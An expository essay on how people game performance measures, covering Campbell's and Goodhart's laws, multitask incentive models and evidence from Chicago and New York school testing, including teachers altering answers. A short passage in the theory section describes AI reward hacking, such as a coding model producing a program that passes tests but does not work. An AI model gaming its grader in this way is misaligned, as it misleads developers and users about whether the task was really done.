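# Gaming performance measures: evidence from schools, hospitals, companies and rankings, and what it suggests about AI systems

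## What it means to game a measure

People game a performance measure when they raise the number used to judge their work without doing more of the work that the number stands for. For example, a public employment office judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. The interviewers kept their interviews short, and very few applicants found a job. V. F. Ridgway described the office in a 1956 article on the side effects of performance measurement, which Martin summarises in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*. Nobody had to lie, because the count of interviews could be accurate without showing whether the office was finding people work.

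Scholars have written about this problem since at least the 1930s. Psychologists, economists and management researchers came to it in different ways and gave it different names, and AI researchers have since found a version of it in machines.

### Measure and goal

A measure is a recorded number, such as a test score or a waiting time. The goal is what the number should stand for, such as learning or timely care. The evaluator sets and reads the measure, and the evaluated is the party whose work it describes. (Economists call these two the principal and the agent, which is awkward in discussions of AI, where an "agent" is a language model that works through many steps with tools.) The stakes are the rewards and penalties that depend on the measure.

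People can easily confuse a measure with the goal, and sometimes it suits them to do so. Around 1970 a programme in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to specific questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and that they had delivered it. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, reports that most people thought this scandalous. He adds that educators were still arguing about a milder practice, coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests.

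The contractors' defence works only if the goal was to raise the score. If the goal was for the children to read and calculate better, the contractors gamed the measure, meaning that they raised the score in ways that did not serve that goal. Gaming in this sense includes fraud, but it also includes what a sensible employee does, without breaking any rule, when told how their work will be judged.

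A score can also rise without gaming, for example because pupils have learned more. The usual way to check is with an audit measure, a second measure of the same goal that carries no stakes, so nobody has a reason to work on it. If scores rise by ten points on the test that counts and by four on the audit test, the other six points are score inflation, the part of the rise that does not appear on the audit test.

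### Six routes to a better number

There are a limited number of ways to get a better number without doing better work. The most common is effort shifting, which means moving effort from unmeasured work to measured work. Ridgway's article describes production managers whose superiors cared about monthly output records. The managers really did produce the output they recorded, but they did it by keeping the machines running and neglecting repairs and maintenance.

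Selection changes who or what gets measured. Campbell mentions rumours that some remedial programmes admitted only the children with the lowest scores on a first test. Very low scores are partly due to bad luck, which does not usually recur, so these children will do better as a group on a second test even if the teaching achieves nothing.

Reclassification changes an event's recorded category or date without changing the event itself. President Nixon's campaign against crime put pressure on American police departments. According to studies that Campbell cites, its main effect was to change the statistics, because police left some crimes unrecorded and moved others into less serious categories. Where a department's reputation depended on the proportion of crimes it solved, officers could also wait to record a complaint until they had solved it.

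Falsification means recording something that did not happen. Campbell gives an example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick that arose from the same pressure to solve crimes. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the department's figures. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

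Test detection means recognising a test and behaving well only then. For example, a driver who brakes for a speed camera and accelerates once past it keeps a clean record while still speeding elsewhere.

Selective reporting means making many attempts and showing only the best. Suppose a candidate's test scores vary around her true level with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she takes the test ten times and submits only her highest score, that score will on average be about 15 points above her true level, even if she learns nothing between attempts.

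These routes overlap. When managers rated employment office staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, which seems a better measure than the number of interviews, the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. This was partly selection and partly effort shifting. The distinctions still matter for detecting gaming. An auditor who compares the records with the facts will discover falsification and may discover reclassification, but will find nothing wrong with the output figures of a factory that skips its maintenance. An inspection will not reveal test detection if those being evaluated can see the inspection coming.

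### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Warnings about performance measures predate both of the laws people now quote. In 1938 Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, reviewed techniques for evaluating city services such as police, libraries and public health. According to *Holding accountability to account*, they concluded that numbers were mostly unsuitable, because the services had several purposes that were hard to define and harder to weigh against each other, and nobody could separate a city's competence from the conditions in which it worked.

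Ridgway looked more closely at behaviour. He examined both single measures and the obvious ways to fix them, and found the fixes unconvincing. With several measures, people have to judge for themselves whether a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. Combining the measures into one weighted score removes that problem, but when the US Air Force used such a score, it led to conflict between crews and distorted communication.

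Campbell gave the problem its best-known formulation in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, a version of which he had presented at a conference in 1974. He proposed what he called pessimistic laws, at least for the United States. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the likelier it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In other words, both the indicator's accuracy and the work it measures get worse. The false confessions had both effects, since they made the crime figures less accurate and burglars got lighter sentences for helping the police look good.

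Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of it is telling. People in Chicago trusted the census more than election results, even though elections had elaborate safeguards against fraud and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs and money, while until recently nobody had used the census for much. He also drew on studies of Soviet industry. Total weight and number of items were both reasonable summaries of what a factory produced until planners set targets for them. A nail factory then made its largest nails when the target was weight and its smallest when the target was the number of items.

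Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1970, research by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable relation between the quantity of money in the British economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue that it could control the growth of money through interest rates, without direct limits on bank lending, and it moved to that system in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relation implied. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to the new system itself. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such high interest on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. A narrower measure of money, on which the Bank relied less, behaved as before. Goodhart noticed that in other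 developed countries, too, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart stated his law as a joke in a footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. Whenever a government "seeks to rely on a previously observed statistical regularity for control purposes", he wrote, "that regularity will collapse". Most later writers quote a slightly softer wording, in which the regularity will only "tend to collapse" under pressure. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law concerns genuine regularities, not spurious correlations. A genuine regularity can still depend on the institutions of its time, so a change in how people use it can destroy it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the most widely circulated version, that a measure ceases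 to be a good measure once it becomes a target, in a 1997 article about British universities.

Campbell's law and Goodhart's law overlap less than people often assume. Campbell had in mind people who tried to change a number because their careers depended on it. In Goodhart's case, the banks wanted deposits, and their efforts to get them changed what the money figures meant. Nobody was trying to look good to the Bank of England. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell arguably had the idea first. His law also describes most of what people mean by gaming.

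In a third statement, also from 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr blamed the evaluator. One example in his article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", is the university that hopes for good teaching but promotes people for their research. On Kerr's account, the result is unsurprising because organisations get the behaviour they reward.

### Paying for one task out of several

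Neither law is quantitative, and neither explains when a measure will do more harm than good. Economists took up that question around 1990. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, started from the observation that most jobs consist of several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. The standard theory of incentives at the time treated work as a single quantity, which implied that a bonus for results is nearly always useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example was the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics said this would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

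In their model the evaluated chooses how much effort to put into each of *n* tasks, *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), at a personal cost *C*(*t*). The work produces a benefit *B*(*t*), which goes to the evaluator. The evaluator cannot see *t* and may not be able to see *B*(*t*) either. What the evaluator does see is a set of signals,

*x* = μ(*t*) + ε,

where μ(*t*) is the part that depends on effort and ε is random noise. Pay is a fixed wage β plus a bonus rate α on each signal, so *w* = αᵀ*x* + β. The evaluated therefore chooses *t* to make

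αᵀμ(*t*) − *C*(*t*)

as large as possible. The benefit *B* does not appear in that expression, and this is the whole difficulty. The evaluator, knowing how the evaluated will respond, sets the bonus rates to maximise

*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*αᵀΣα.

The last term is the cost of giving a cautious person uncertain pay. In it, *r* measures how much the person dislikes risk, and Σ describes the noise in the signals.

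Suppose a worker has two tasks, only one of which can be measured, and an hour of work is equally tiring on either. Any bonus on the measured task makes an hour there worth more to the worker than an hour on the other, so the unmeasured task gets no time. If the evaluator needs both tasks done, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even though an objective measure is available and people would respond strongly to a bonus based on it. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If they would do none, having them work only on the measured task may be better than nothing.

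Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result is that the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks that compete with it for time get harder to measure. They use this to explain why a newspaper may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary. The result also suggests that employers can reduce the problem without a better measure by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) calls the problem "multi-tasking" and reports that empirical studies had found people moving their effort towards whatever earned them money.

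Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that the efficiency of an incentive contract depends on how the performance measure is related to the evaluator's goal. Precision is not enough, because a contract can go wrong even when the person being evaluated does not mind risk, in which case noise in the measure does no harm.

A simple version shows why. Suppose that a unit of effort adds *v* to the goal and *p* to the measure, and that both vary from case to case in ways that the evaluated can see and the evaluator cannot. Ridgway's article has a good example in the investigators at a law enforcement agency who had a quota of eight cases a month. They knew which cases were urgent (high *v*) and which they could close quickly (high *p*), and towards the end of the month they took the quick ones. Let effort *a* cost *a*²/2, and let the evaluator pay *b* for each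 point on the measure. The evaluated then chooses *a* = *bp*, when the ideal would have been *a* = *v*. Writing E for an average over all cases, the best bonus rate is E[*vp*]/E[*p*²], and the share of the attainable value that this contract secures is

(E[*vp*])² / (E[*v*²] · E[*p*²]).

The share is 1 if *p* is always proportional to *v*, and 0 if effort that raises the measure does nothing on average for the goal. Random noise that nobody can influence does not enter the formula, because it gives the people being evaluated no reason to do one thing rather than another. The count of closed cases had hardly any noise. Noise does hurt people who dislike risk by making their pay uncertain, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's last term, but it does not by itself misdirect effort.

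### A worked example

Suppose someone has ten units of effort to divide between two kinds of work, only one of which is measured. The value of each kind is the square root of the effort put into it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The score is the value of the measured work, and total value is the sum of both. An even split gives the highest total value, 4.47, and a score of 2.24.

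Suppose a share λ of a person's motivation comes from the score and the remaining 1 − λ from the goal itself. Measured work has a weight of 1 because it serves both, while unmeasured work has a weight of only 1 − λ. If *e*₁ is measured effort and *e*₂ is unmeasured effort, the person maximises √*e*₁ + (1 − λ)√*e*₂, which gives *e*₁ : *e*₂ = 1 : (1 − λ)². When half of the motivation comes from the score, the ratio is four to one, so the split is 8 and 2. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), the source of this notation, proves a related theorem about AI systems.

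An activity can also raise the score but do nothing for the goal, such as drilling the quirks of one particular test. It adds the square root of the effort spent on it to the score, with weight λ. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for such activities, and they mention manipulating accounting figures as an example.

| Motivation from the score | Score-only activity available? | Effort on measured, unmeasured and score-only work | Change in score | Change in total value |
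|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5, 5, 0 | – | – |
| One half | No | 8, 2, 0 | +26% | −5% |
| Nine tenths | No | 9.9, 0.1, 0 | +41% | −23% |
| One half | Yes | 6.7, 1.7, 1.7 | +73% | −13% |
| Nine tenths | Yes | 5.5, 0.05, 4.5 | +99% | −42% |

In every row the score rises and the value falls. An evaluator who sees only the score would think performance had improved, and would be most impressed by the row that loses the most value. But the size of the rise doesn't reliably indicate the size of the loss. A 73% rise accompanies a 13% loss, while a 41% rise accompanies a 23% loss. Moving from an even split to 8 and 2 reduces the total value by only a twentieth, because the neglected work still gets its most productive hours, and the losses become large only when it gets almost none.

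The example holds total effort at ten units, which leaves out a possible benefit of incentives, since one reason to attach stakes to a measure is to make people work harder. If half of the motivation comes from the score and there is no score-only activity, 11% more effort would restore the original total value, and anything beyond that would be a net gain. If nine tenths comes from the score, it would take 67% more. Stakes can therefore do some good even when people game the measure. Whether the benefit from extra effort exceeds the harm from gaming depends on the case and cannot be determined from theory alone.

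### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures that go under the name of Goodhart's law by their mechanism. They distinguish four:

- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest also means choosing whatever had the most luck or error in its score.
- Extremal: very high scores lie outside the range in which anyone observed the link between measure and goal, and the link may not hold there.
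- Causal: the evaluator's own intervention changes or cuts the connection that made the measure informative.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims acts on the measure, knowing how the evaluator will use it.

Gaming falls under the adversarial category, where Manheim and Garrabrant also put Campbell's law. The regressional effect occurs even when no one misbehaves, and they regard it as unavoidable for any imperfect measure. If error varies as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, the best estimate for a school that scores 20 points above average is that its true quality is only 10 points above average. A disappointing result after a high score therefore does not prove gaming. Someone who suspects gaming has to show that the gap is larger than chance would produce, or find evidence of how people gamed the measure.

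Their paper is addressed partly to AI researchers, who call gaming by an AI system "reward hacking". Developers train many AI systems with a grader, often another program, that scores what the system produces, and they adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Reward hacking occurs when the system gets a high score from its grader without doing the intended task. For instance, a coding model might produce a program that passes the tests but does not work. The developer is the evaluator, the grader's score is the measure and the intended task is the goal. The arithmetic of the worked example is the same whether the evaluated is a person or an AI system.

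Gaming therefore takes the same form in people and AI systems, but its causes may differ. People who game a measure usually know what the evaluator wanted, and they have wages to earn or a boss to satisfy. The equations don't depend on any of this, so they cannot show whether anything similar lies behind an AI system's behaviour, or whether a remedy that works on people would work on it.

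## Test scores in Chicago's schools

American schools offer unusually good evidence on score inflation because pupils often take more than one test in the same subject, but only one has stakes attached. Chicago is among the most closely studied cases. In 1996 the city's public schools began making pupils repeat a year, and threatening teachers with dismissal, based on a single test. The city also recorded every pupil's answers, which economists later used to work out how teachers and pupils had raised the scores.

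People had suspected for some time that scores were inflated. In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, was surprised that his state's pupils kept scoring above the national average on commercial tests when the state did badly on other measures. He surveyed the other states and found that all of them were above average in the elementary grades. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town on the radio where all the children are above average (Phelps, 2010, *The Source of Lake Wobegon*). Cannell mainly blamed dishonest educators and lax security. Other researchers suspected that the teaching was the cause, and a group of them set out to test this.

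### Bringing back an old test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied third graders in a large, poor, urban school district. They promised not to name the district or its tests. Many other districts had refused to take part because of the political risk, and one pulled out a few weeks before testing.

Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers called Test C, then switched to a similar one, Test B. The district published every school's results, and people regarded the testing as high-stakes. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Teachers had had no reason to prepare pupils for Test C since the switch, so the researchers could use it to check the Test B scores.

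The scores are in grade equivalents, which express a result as a year and month of schooling. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade. It was the national average for third graders at the time of year when the district held its tests.

| Year | Test | Did it count? | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | Yes | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | Yes (first year) | 3.7 |
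| 1990 | B | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | No | 3.83 |

Published scores fell when the new test arrived and recovered within three years. Over the same period, scores on the old test fell by about four months of schooling. The gap between the two tests in 1990 was wider than the table suggests, because the publisher of Test B had compared pupils with a more recent and higher-scoring national sample. On similar norms, the median school scored 3.7 on Test C, which was average for the country and six months behind its result on Test B.

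The comparison shows that the schools did well on whichever test they were preparing for. It does not show that the district's pupils had learned less mathematics by 1990 than their predecessors had by 1986. The 1986 score was probably inflated too, because Test C was then the test that counted. About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, and their median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

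Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one of them scored three years and three months lower. The highest school median on Test B was 8.4, which put a typical third grader in that school level with eighth graders, while the highest on Test C was 5.1. Part of the difference came from Test B's scale, which stretched out the top scores. But the top schools had also pulled further ahead each year, and Koretz and colleagues suspected test preparation.

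In a small sample, the researchers found no sign that pupils did worse because they didn't try hard on a test that didn't count. A few weeks after the real Test B, they gave these pupils a parallel form, with the same content and layout but different questions. If pupils were not trying on the researchers' tests, they should have done worse on this one as well. But in mathematics the median was at the 78th percentile on both forms, and in reading and vocabulary the two forms were within two percentile points of each other.

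The parallel form also made some kinds of cheating an unlikely explanation, because teachers who had taught the actual questions or corrected their pupils' answer sheets could not have helped them with new questions that the researchers brought in. But only about 135 children took the parallel form, and they were stronger than the sample as a whole. They had also just had practice on a very similar test, which might have made up for some loss of effort. Koretz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate these influences.

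Another possibility is that Tests B and C covered different mathematics. The researchers therefore wrote their own test, which matched Test B and the district's curriculum in content but asked questions in other ways, some of them open-ended. Because open-ended questions tend to be harder, the researchers first worked out which scores on the two tests were equivalent, using pupils in two other districts that had no particular reason to prepare for Test B. After this adjustment, the district's pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B, or about seven months of schooling. In reading, the gap was 7 points, or three months.

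Overall, the evidence of score inflation was weaker in reading than in mathematics. Reading scores on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986, as mathematics scores had, but reading scores on Test B had hardly risen since its introduction, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. Koretz and colleagues had expected less inflation in reading, because earlier work on the Lake Wobegon effect had found more in mathematics.

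They concluded that teachers were concentrating on material specific to the test that counted. People usually call this teaching to the test, a phrase that covers quite different practices. One teacher may spend more time on fractions because they are on the test. This should improve pupils' scores on any reasonable test of fractions, and supporters of accountability want it to happen, provided that the test covers things worth knowing. Another teacher may drill the one layout in which the test always presents a fraction, which may improve scores only on that test. Only the second teacher is clearly gaming the measure, although the first may be too if the extra time comes from something equally important that the test leaves out.

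### Chicago raises the stakes

Chicago's reform made it possible to study what happens when the stakes of a test rise. The 1991 study could not show this, because it compared two tests in a district where the stakes were already high. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) followed the city's pupils from three years before the reform to four years after it.

One of the new rules required children in third, sixth and eighth grade to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test that the city had used for many years. The minimum was roughly the 20th percentile nationally. Children who missed it went to summer school for six weeks and took the test again, and most of those who failed a second time repeated the year. In 1997 nearly half of the third graders subject to the rule failed in the spring, and about a fifth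 repeated the grade.

Under the other rule, the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national average in reading. If the school did not improve, the city could dismiss or reassign its staff. In the first year, 71 elementary schools with more than 45,000 pupils were on probation. The city closed hardly any schools, but teachers in schools on probation told researchers that they were extremely worried about their jobs.

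Scores on the Iowa test rose sharply. Jacob used pupils' backgrounds, their earlier results and the trend before the reform to predict what later pupils would have scored without the reform. By 2000 the actual scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 in reading. A gain of 0.30 would move a median pupil to about the 62nd percentile. For comparison, an experiment in Tennessee that cut early elementary classes from 22 pupils to 15 raised scores by about 0.20 standard deviations.

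The rise in Chicago's scores was not part of a regional trend. Jacob compared the city with Cincinnati, Gary, Indianapolis, Milwaukee and St. Louis, none of which had a similar policy, and with other urban districts in Illinois. Chicago's scores moved closely with theirs until 1996, then rose while theirs stayed roughly level. The gains were also largest in the schools most at risk of probation.

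Illinois also ran a state test, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, which Chicago did not use in its promotion and probation rules. Chicago's scores on it had been catching up with those of other poor urban districts since the early 1990s. They kept rising after 1996, but the new rules did not speed up the rise, except to some extent in eighth grade. After adjusting for the earlier trend and for changes in the pupil population, Jacob estimated that the reform had a slightly negative effect on state test scores, with a clear fall in the city's strongest schools.

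The state test was an imperfect audit measure. Local newspapers had long ranked schools by it, the state began using it in 1995 to put weak schools on a watch list, and in those years the city placed little emphasis on the Iowa test. Some teachers may therefore have prepared pupils for the state test in the early 1990s and then switched to the Iowa test, which would have made state scores less inflated as Iowa scores became more so. The state test also required more problem-solving. These points make it hard to tell how much of the rise in Iowa scores was inflation. Nor can one test's gain simply be subtracted from the other's, because Jacob measured one against the spread between pupils and the other against the spread between schools. But it is clear enough that the state test did not show a gain as large as the one on the Iowa test.

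### What pupils got better at

Pupils' answers to individual questions give a better idea of where the gains came from. Chicago had used the same form of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could compare how pupils did on identical questions before and after the reform.

In mathematics, the proportion of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills, such as arithmetic and number concepts, and by 1.7 points for more complex skills, such as estimation, reading graphs and solving word problems. Pupils improved by 5.7 points on calculations with fractions but hardly at all on multi-step word problems. The topics that improved most were relatively easy to teach and made up more of the Iowa test than of the state test. In a separate survey, teachers said they spent more time on preparation for the Iowa test and adjusted their lessons to fit it.

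In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but much more on questions near the end of the test. The proportion of correct answers rose by 3.6 percentage points in the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 in the last fifth, after Jacob adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. He attributes this to stamina, meaning that children who used to give up before the end now kept concentrating. He found no such pattern in mathematics, probably because that test came in several short sections.

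Jacob estimated that increased guessing could account for at most 10 to 15% of the gains. Pupils had room to guess more, since before the reform about a fifth of them left some reading questions blank and almost two fifths left some mathematics questions blank, although wrong answers carried no penalty. But after the reform they also correctly answered a larger share of the questions they attempted, which would not have happened if they had only been guessing more.

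Extra effort is hard to classify as either learning or gaming. A girl who now works to the end of the test has not become a better reader by doing so, but she isn't gaming the measure in any objectionable way, and her new score may reflect her reading more accurately than the old one did. Her score on the state test may not have risen at all, because nothing depended on her result there. Some of the gap between the two tests may therefore exist because earlier Iowa scores were too low, and if so, it is misleading to call the whole gap inflation.

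### Who counted and who got attention

Schools could also improve their results by changing which pupils' scores counted. Chicago did not count the scores of many children in special education, and some of these children did not take the test. After the reform, schools placed more pupils in special education. By 1998 the rate was 1 to 3 percentage points (14 to 24%) higher than Jacob would have expected without the reform. The increase was concentrated in the lowest-achieving schools. Among sixth graders with low earlier scores, these schools increased placements by half, schools in the middle range increased them by about a third, and the highest-achieving schools did not increase them.

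Teachers also held back more children in grades the promotion rule did not cover. A weak second grader who repeats second grade reaches the third-grade test a year older and with an extra year of teaching. The share of pupils repeating second grade doubled between 1993–95 and 1997. In fourth, fifth and seventh grade it rose by 150 to 200%, though from only about 1%.

These decisions mattered a great deal to the children concerned, but there was little solid evidence at the time on whether either practice helped or harmed them in the long run. Selection accounts for very little of the rise in the city's average, however. When Jacob added back the pupils whose scores the city had left out, and estimated scores for those who had not taken the test, the results stayed much the same.

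The rules also affected which of the remaining pupils got their teachers' attention. A school on the edge of probation gained nothing from raising the score of a child who was already above the national average, and little from raising the score of one who had no chance of reaching it. In Jacob's data, children who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below that range, although the differences between schools were larger than those between pupils.

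In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) studied sixth graders after the 1996 reform and fifth graders after No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that required every state to test pupils and judge schools by the results. In both cases, scores rose among children in the middle of the distribution. The least advantaged children did not score higher in reading or mathematics, and the evidence for the most advantaged was mixed. They concluded that the choice of pass mark determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different ability.

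Teachers are shifting effort from some children to others, which the average score does not show. This shift also results from the evaluator's choice of measure. A pass rate changes only when a pupil crosses the passing mark, so it rewards teachers for working with pupils just below that mark. Measuring each pupil's progress instead would give teachers some reason to work with everybody.

Teachers also shifted effort between subjects, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. Scores in science and social studies, which carried no stakes in Chicago, rose after the reform, but the gains in reading and mathematics were two to four times as large. Low-achieving pupils made the smallest gains in science and social studies, which suggests that schools cut time on those subjects mainly for pupils at risk of failing the reading and mathematics tests.

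### Catching teachers who changed the answers

Some teachers falsified the results. The economist Steven Levitt says in Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* that both sides in the debate over testing had overlooked this risk. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt developed a way to detect cheating from the answers alone and applied it to Chicago's test records from 1993 to 2000. They could not check the answer sheets for erasures, so they looked for two kinds of statistical evidence.

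One was a gain that disappeared. If a teacher corrects her pupils' answers, their scores jump that year, but the children have learned nothing extra, so the next year they gain very little or even fall back. A very good teacher also produces a jump, but more of it should last. Jacob and Levitt ranked every classroom by its average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and ranked it again by how much the same pupils gained the following year. They then calculated

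SCORE = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

Squaring gives extra weight to the most extreme swings. A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next has a SCORE of 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, close to the maximum of 2. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then has an ordinary year, at 0.50, has a SCORE of 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

The other evidence was unusual patterns of answers. The quickest way for a teacher to cheat is to fill in the same answers to a run of questions on many answer sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched each classroom for the block of identical answers that was least likely to have arisen by chance, given the pupils' other results and their backgrounds. It would be suspicious if fifteen weak pupils all gave the same correct answers to the last five questions, but not if ten bright pupils all got the first five right, because those questions are usually easy. The researchers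 also measured how closely the answers in a class agreed over the whole test and whether the agreement was concentrated on a few questions, and they looked for pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

Neither kind of evidence is enough alone. A class might give similar answers because its teacher spent weeks on one topic, or it might have a lucky year. In ordinary classrooms, however, the two kinds of evidence were almost unrelated, so only a few classes should have been extreme on both by coincidence. Many more were, and the excess gives an estimate of how many teachers cheated.

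Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheat in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms a year. They looked for altered or supplied answers, a method that would probably miss a teacher who allowed extra time. When they tested the method by altering answers themselves, it failed to detect many moderate cases.

They also checked the method on real classrooms. With the city's cooperation, they retested some classes under conditions in which teachers could not interfere. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged for likely cheating, while the other retested classes kept their gains.

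Cheating increased with the stakes. After 1996 it rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or high-achieving ones, where few pupils were in danger of failing. It was less common in mixed-grade classes, where it was harder to do because pupils took two different tests at once, and in classes with many pupils whose scores the city did not count, where it was less useful.

According to Jacob, however, the increase in cheating could explain only an extremely small part of the citywide rise in scores. As a rough calculation, suppose that 5% of classes cheated, that none had done so before the reform, and that cheating raised the score of every pupil in those classes by a full grade equivalent. The city's average would then rise by 0.05 grade equivalents, a tenth of the actual rise in mathematics of about 0.5. These assumptions overstate the increase in cheating that Jacob and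 Levitt detected.

In New York, teachers altered scores far more often, though only near the pass mark. In a 2019 paper, Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff studied the Regents examinations, which the state's pupils had to pass to graduate from high school. Teachers marked the exams of pupils at their own school, and in mathematics and science they had to re-mark any exam that fell just short of a pass. Scores were bunched just above the pass mark, with surprisingly few just below it. The researchers estimated that teachers had raised about 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen slightly short.

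Two changes to the marking ended the practice. The state stopped the second marking in 2011, and New York City then moved marking to central sites where teachers did not mark their own school's papers. The stakes for pupils stayed the same. Pressure on schools does not seem to have been the main motive, and many teachers probably wanted to help a pupil who had come close. A raised score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses, perhaps because stronger pupils moved on without learning the basics properly.

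### Stakes or security?

The New York case fits an argument by Phelps, who disagrees with most of the research on score inflation. He thinks lax security causes it and that high stakes have been wrongly blamed. He points out that nearly all the tests in Cannell's surveys had no official consequences. School districts bought them, gave them without outside supervision and sometimes used the same questions year after year. Tests with real consequences usually had much stricter security. Eight of the ten states that Phelps classed as having tight security had high-stakes testing, compared with four of the nineteen he classed as lax.

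This disagreement is partly about what "high stakes" means. Phelps reserves the term for consequences set out in law or regulations, such as losing a job or being refused a diploma. The researchers he criticises used a broader definition, under which Cannell's tests did have stakes, because a superintendent could gain from announcing good results to the newspapers. Phelps is still right that scores can become badly inflated without any formal reward or penalty, especially when the people who benefit from the results also run the test.

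Phelps's statistical evidence that test security matters is weak. He measured score inflation by how far a state's results on commercial tests exceeded the national average, after adjusting for its results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP is a federal test that samples pupils across the country and has no consequences for them or their schools. The excess was 10.6 percentage points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security, which is a small difference, and the comparison covered only 23 states. Security had no significant effect when he analysed several factors together in 20 states. Phelps himself says this was not a good test of the idea, because a state that ran several tests could choose which test's security to describe.

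In the same analysis, states with high-stakes testing had, if anything, less inflation, though the result was weak. But Phelps examined whether a state's high-stakes test inflates scores on a separate low-stakes test, while Koretz and colleagues claimed that scores become inflated on the high-stakes test itself. If teachers shift their effort towards that test, scores on other tests might well fall.

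Phelps objects that nobody can replicate the 1991 study, because the district and the tests are still secret, and that it remained a conference paper with preliminary results. He also asks why anyone should expect two different tests to give the same result when curricula vary widely between places and change over time. This is a reasonable question about Test C. But pupils also did much worse on a test that the researchers wrote to match the content of Test B, and the question has less force there.

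He also finds the parallel form puzzling. If the stakes were high, he argues, pupils should have tried harder on the official test and scored better on it. This assumes the stakes were high for the children. In that district, though, the pressure may have come from published school results, which matter more to teachers and principals than to eight-year-olds. Such pressure would change what teachers taught during the year but have little effect on how hard children worked on the day of the test. In Chicago, where children could be made to repeat a grade, Jacob found signs of extra effort.

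Phelps also argues that coaching hardly works. Commercial courses for the SAT, the college admission test, raise scores by about 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. He calls that virtually nothing, but 0.16 is about half of Chicago's whole gain in mathematics. He also cites research suggesting that much larger gains would take nearly as much coaching time as full-time schooling, but schoolteachers have that much time with their students.

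The most direct evidence on the role of test security comes from Jacob and Levitt's retest, although they did not design it for this purpose. Classes that the method had not flagged kept their gains under strict security. These were the great majority of classes, so better security would have left most of Chicago's rise in place. Lax security therefore cannot explain why the state test showed no comparable rise. It can explain falsification, as in New York, and Chicago's records suggest that it does so in combination with high stakes, which give teachers a stronger motive to use whatever opportunities they have.

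### How much was real

Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared results on state tests with results on NAEP, a national test, and found considerable score inflation beyond Chicago, in several states with quite different testing systems. He then examined Texas's results from the 1990s question by question. Among fourth graders, differences in the skills the two tests covered and in the format of their questions explained why scores had risen faster on the state's test. Among eighth graders they did not, and the cause of the remaining gap is unclear.

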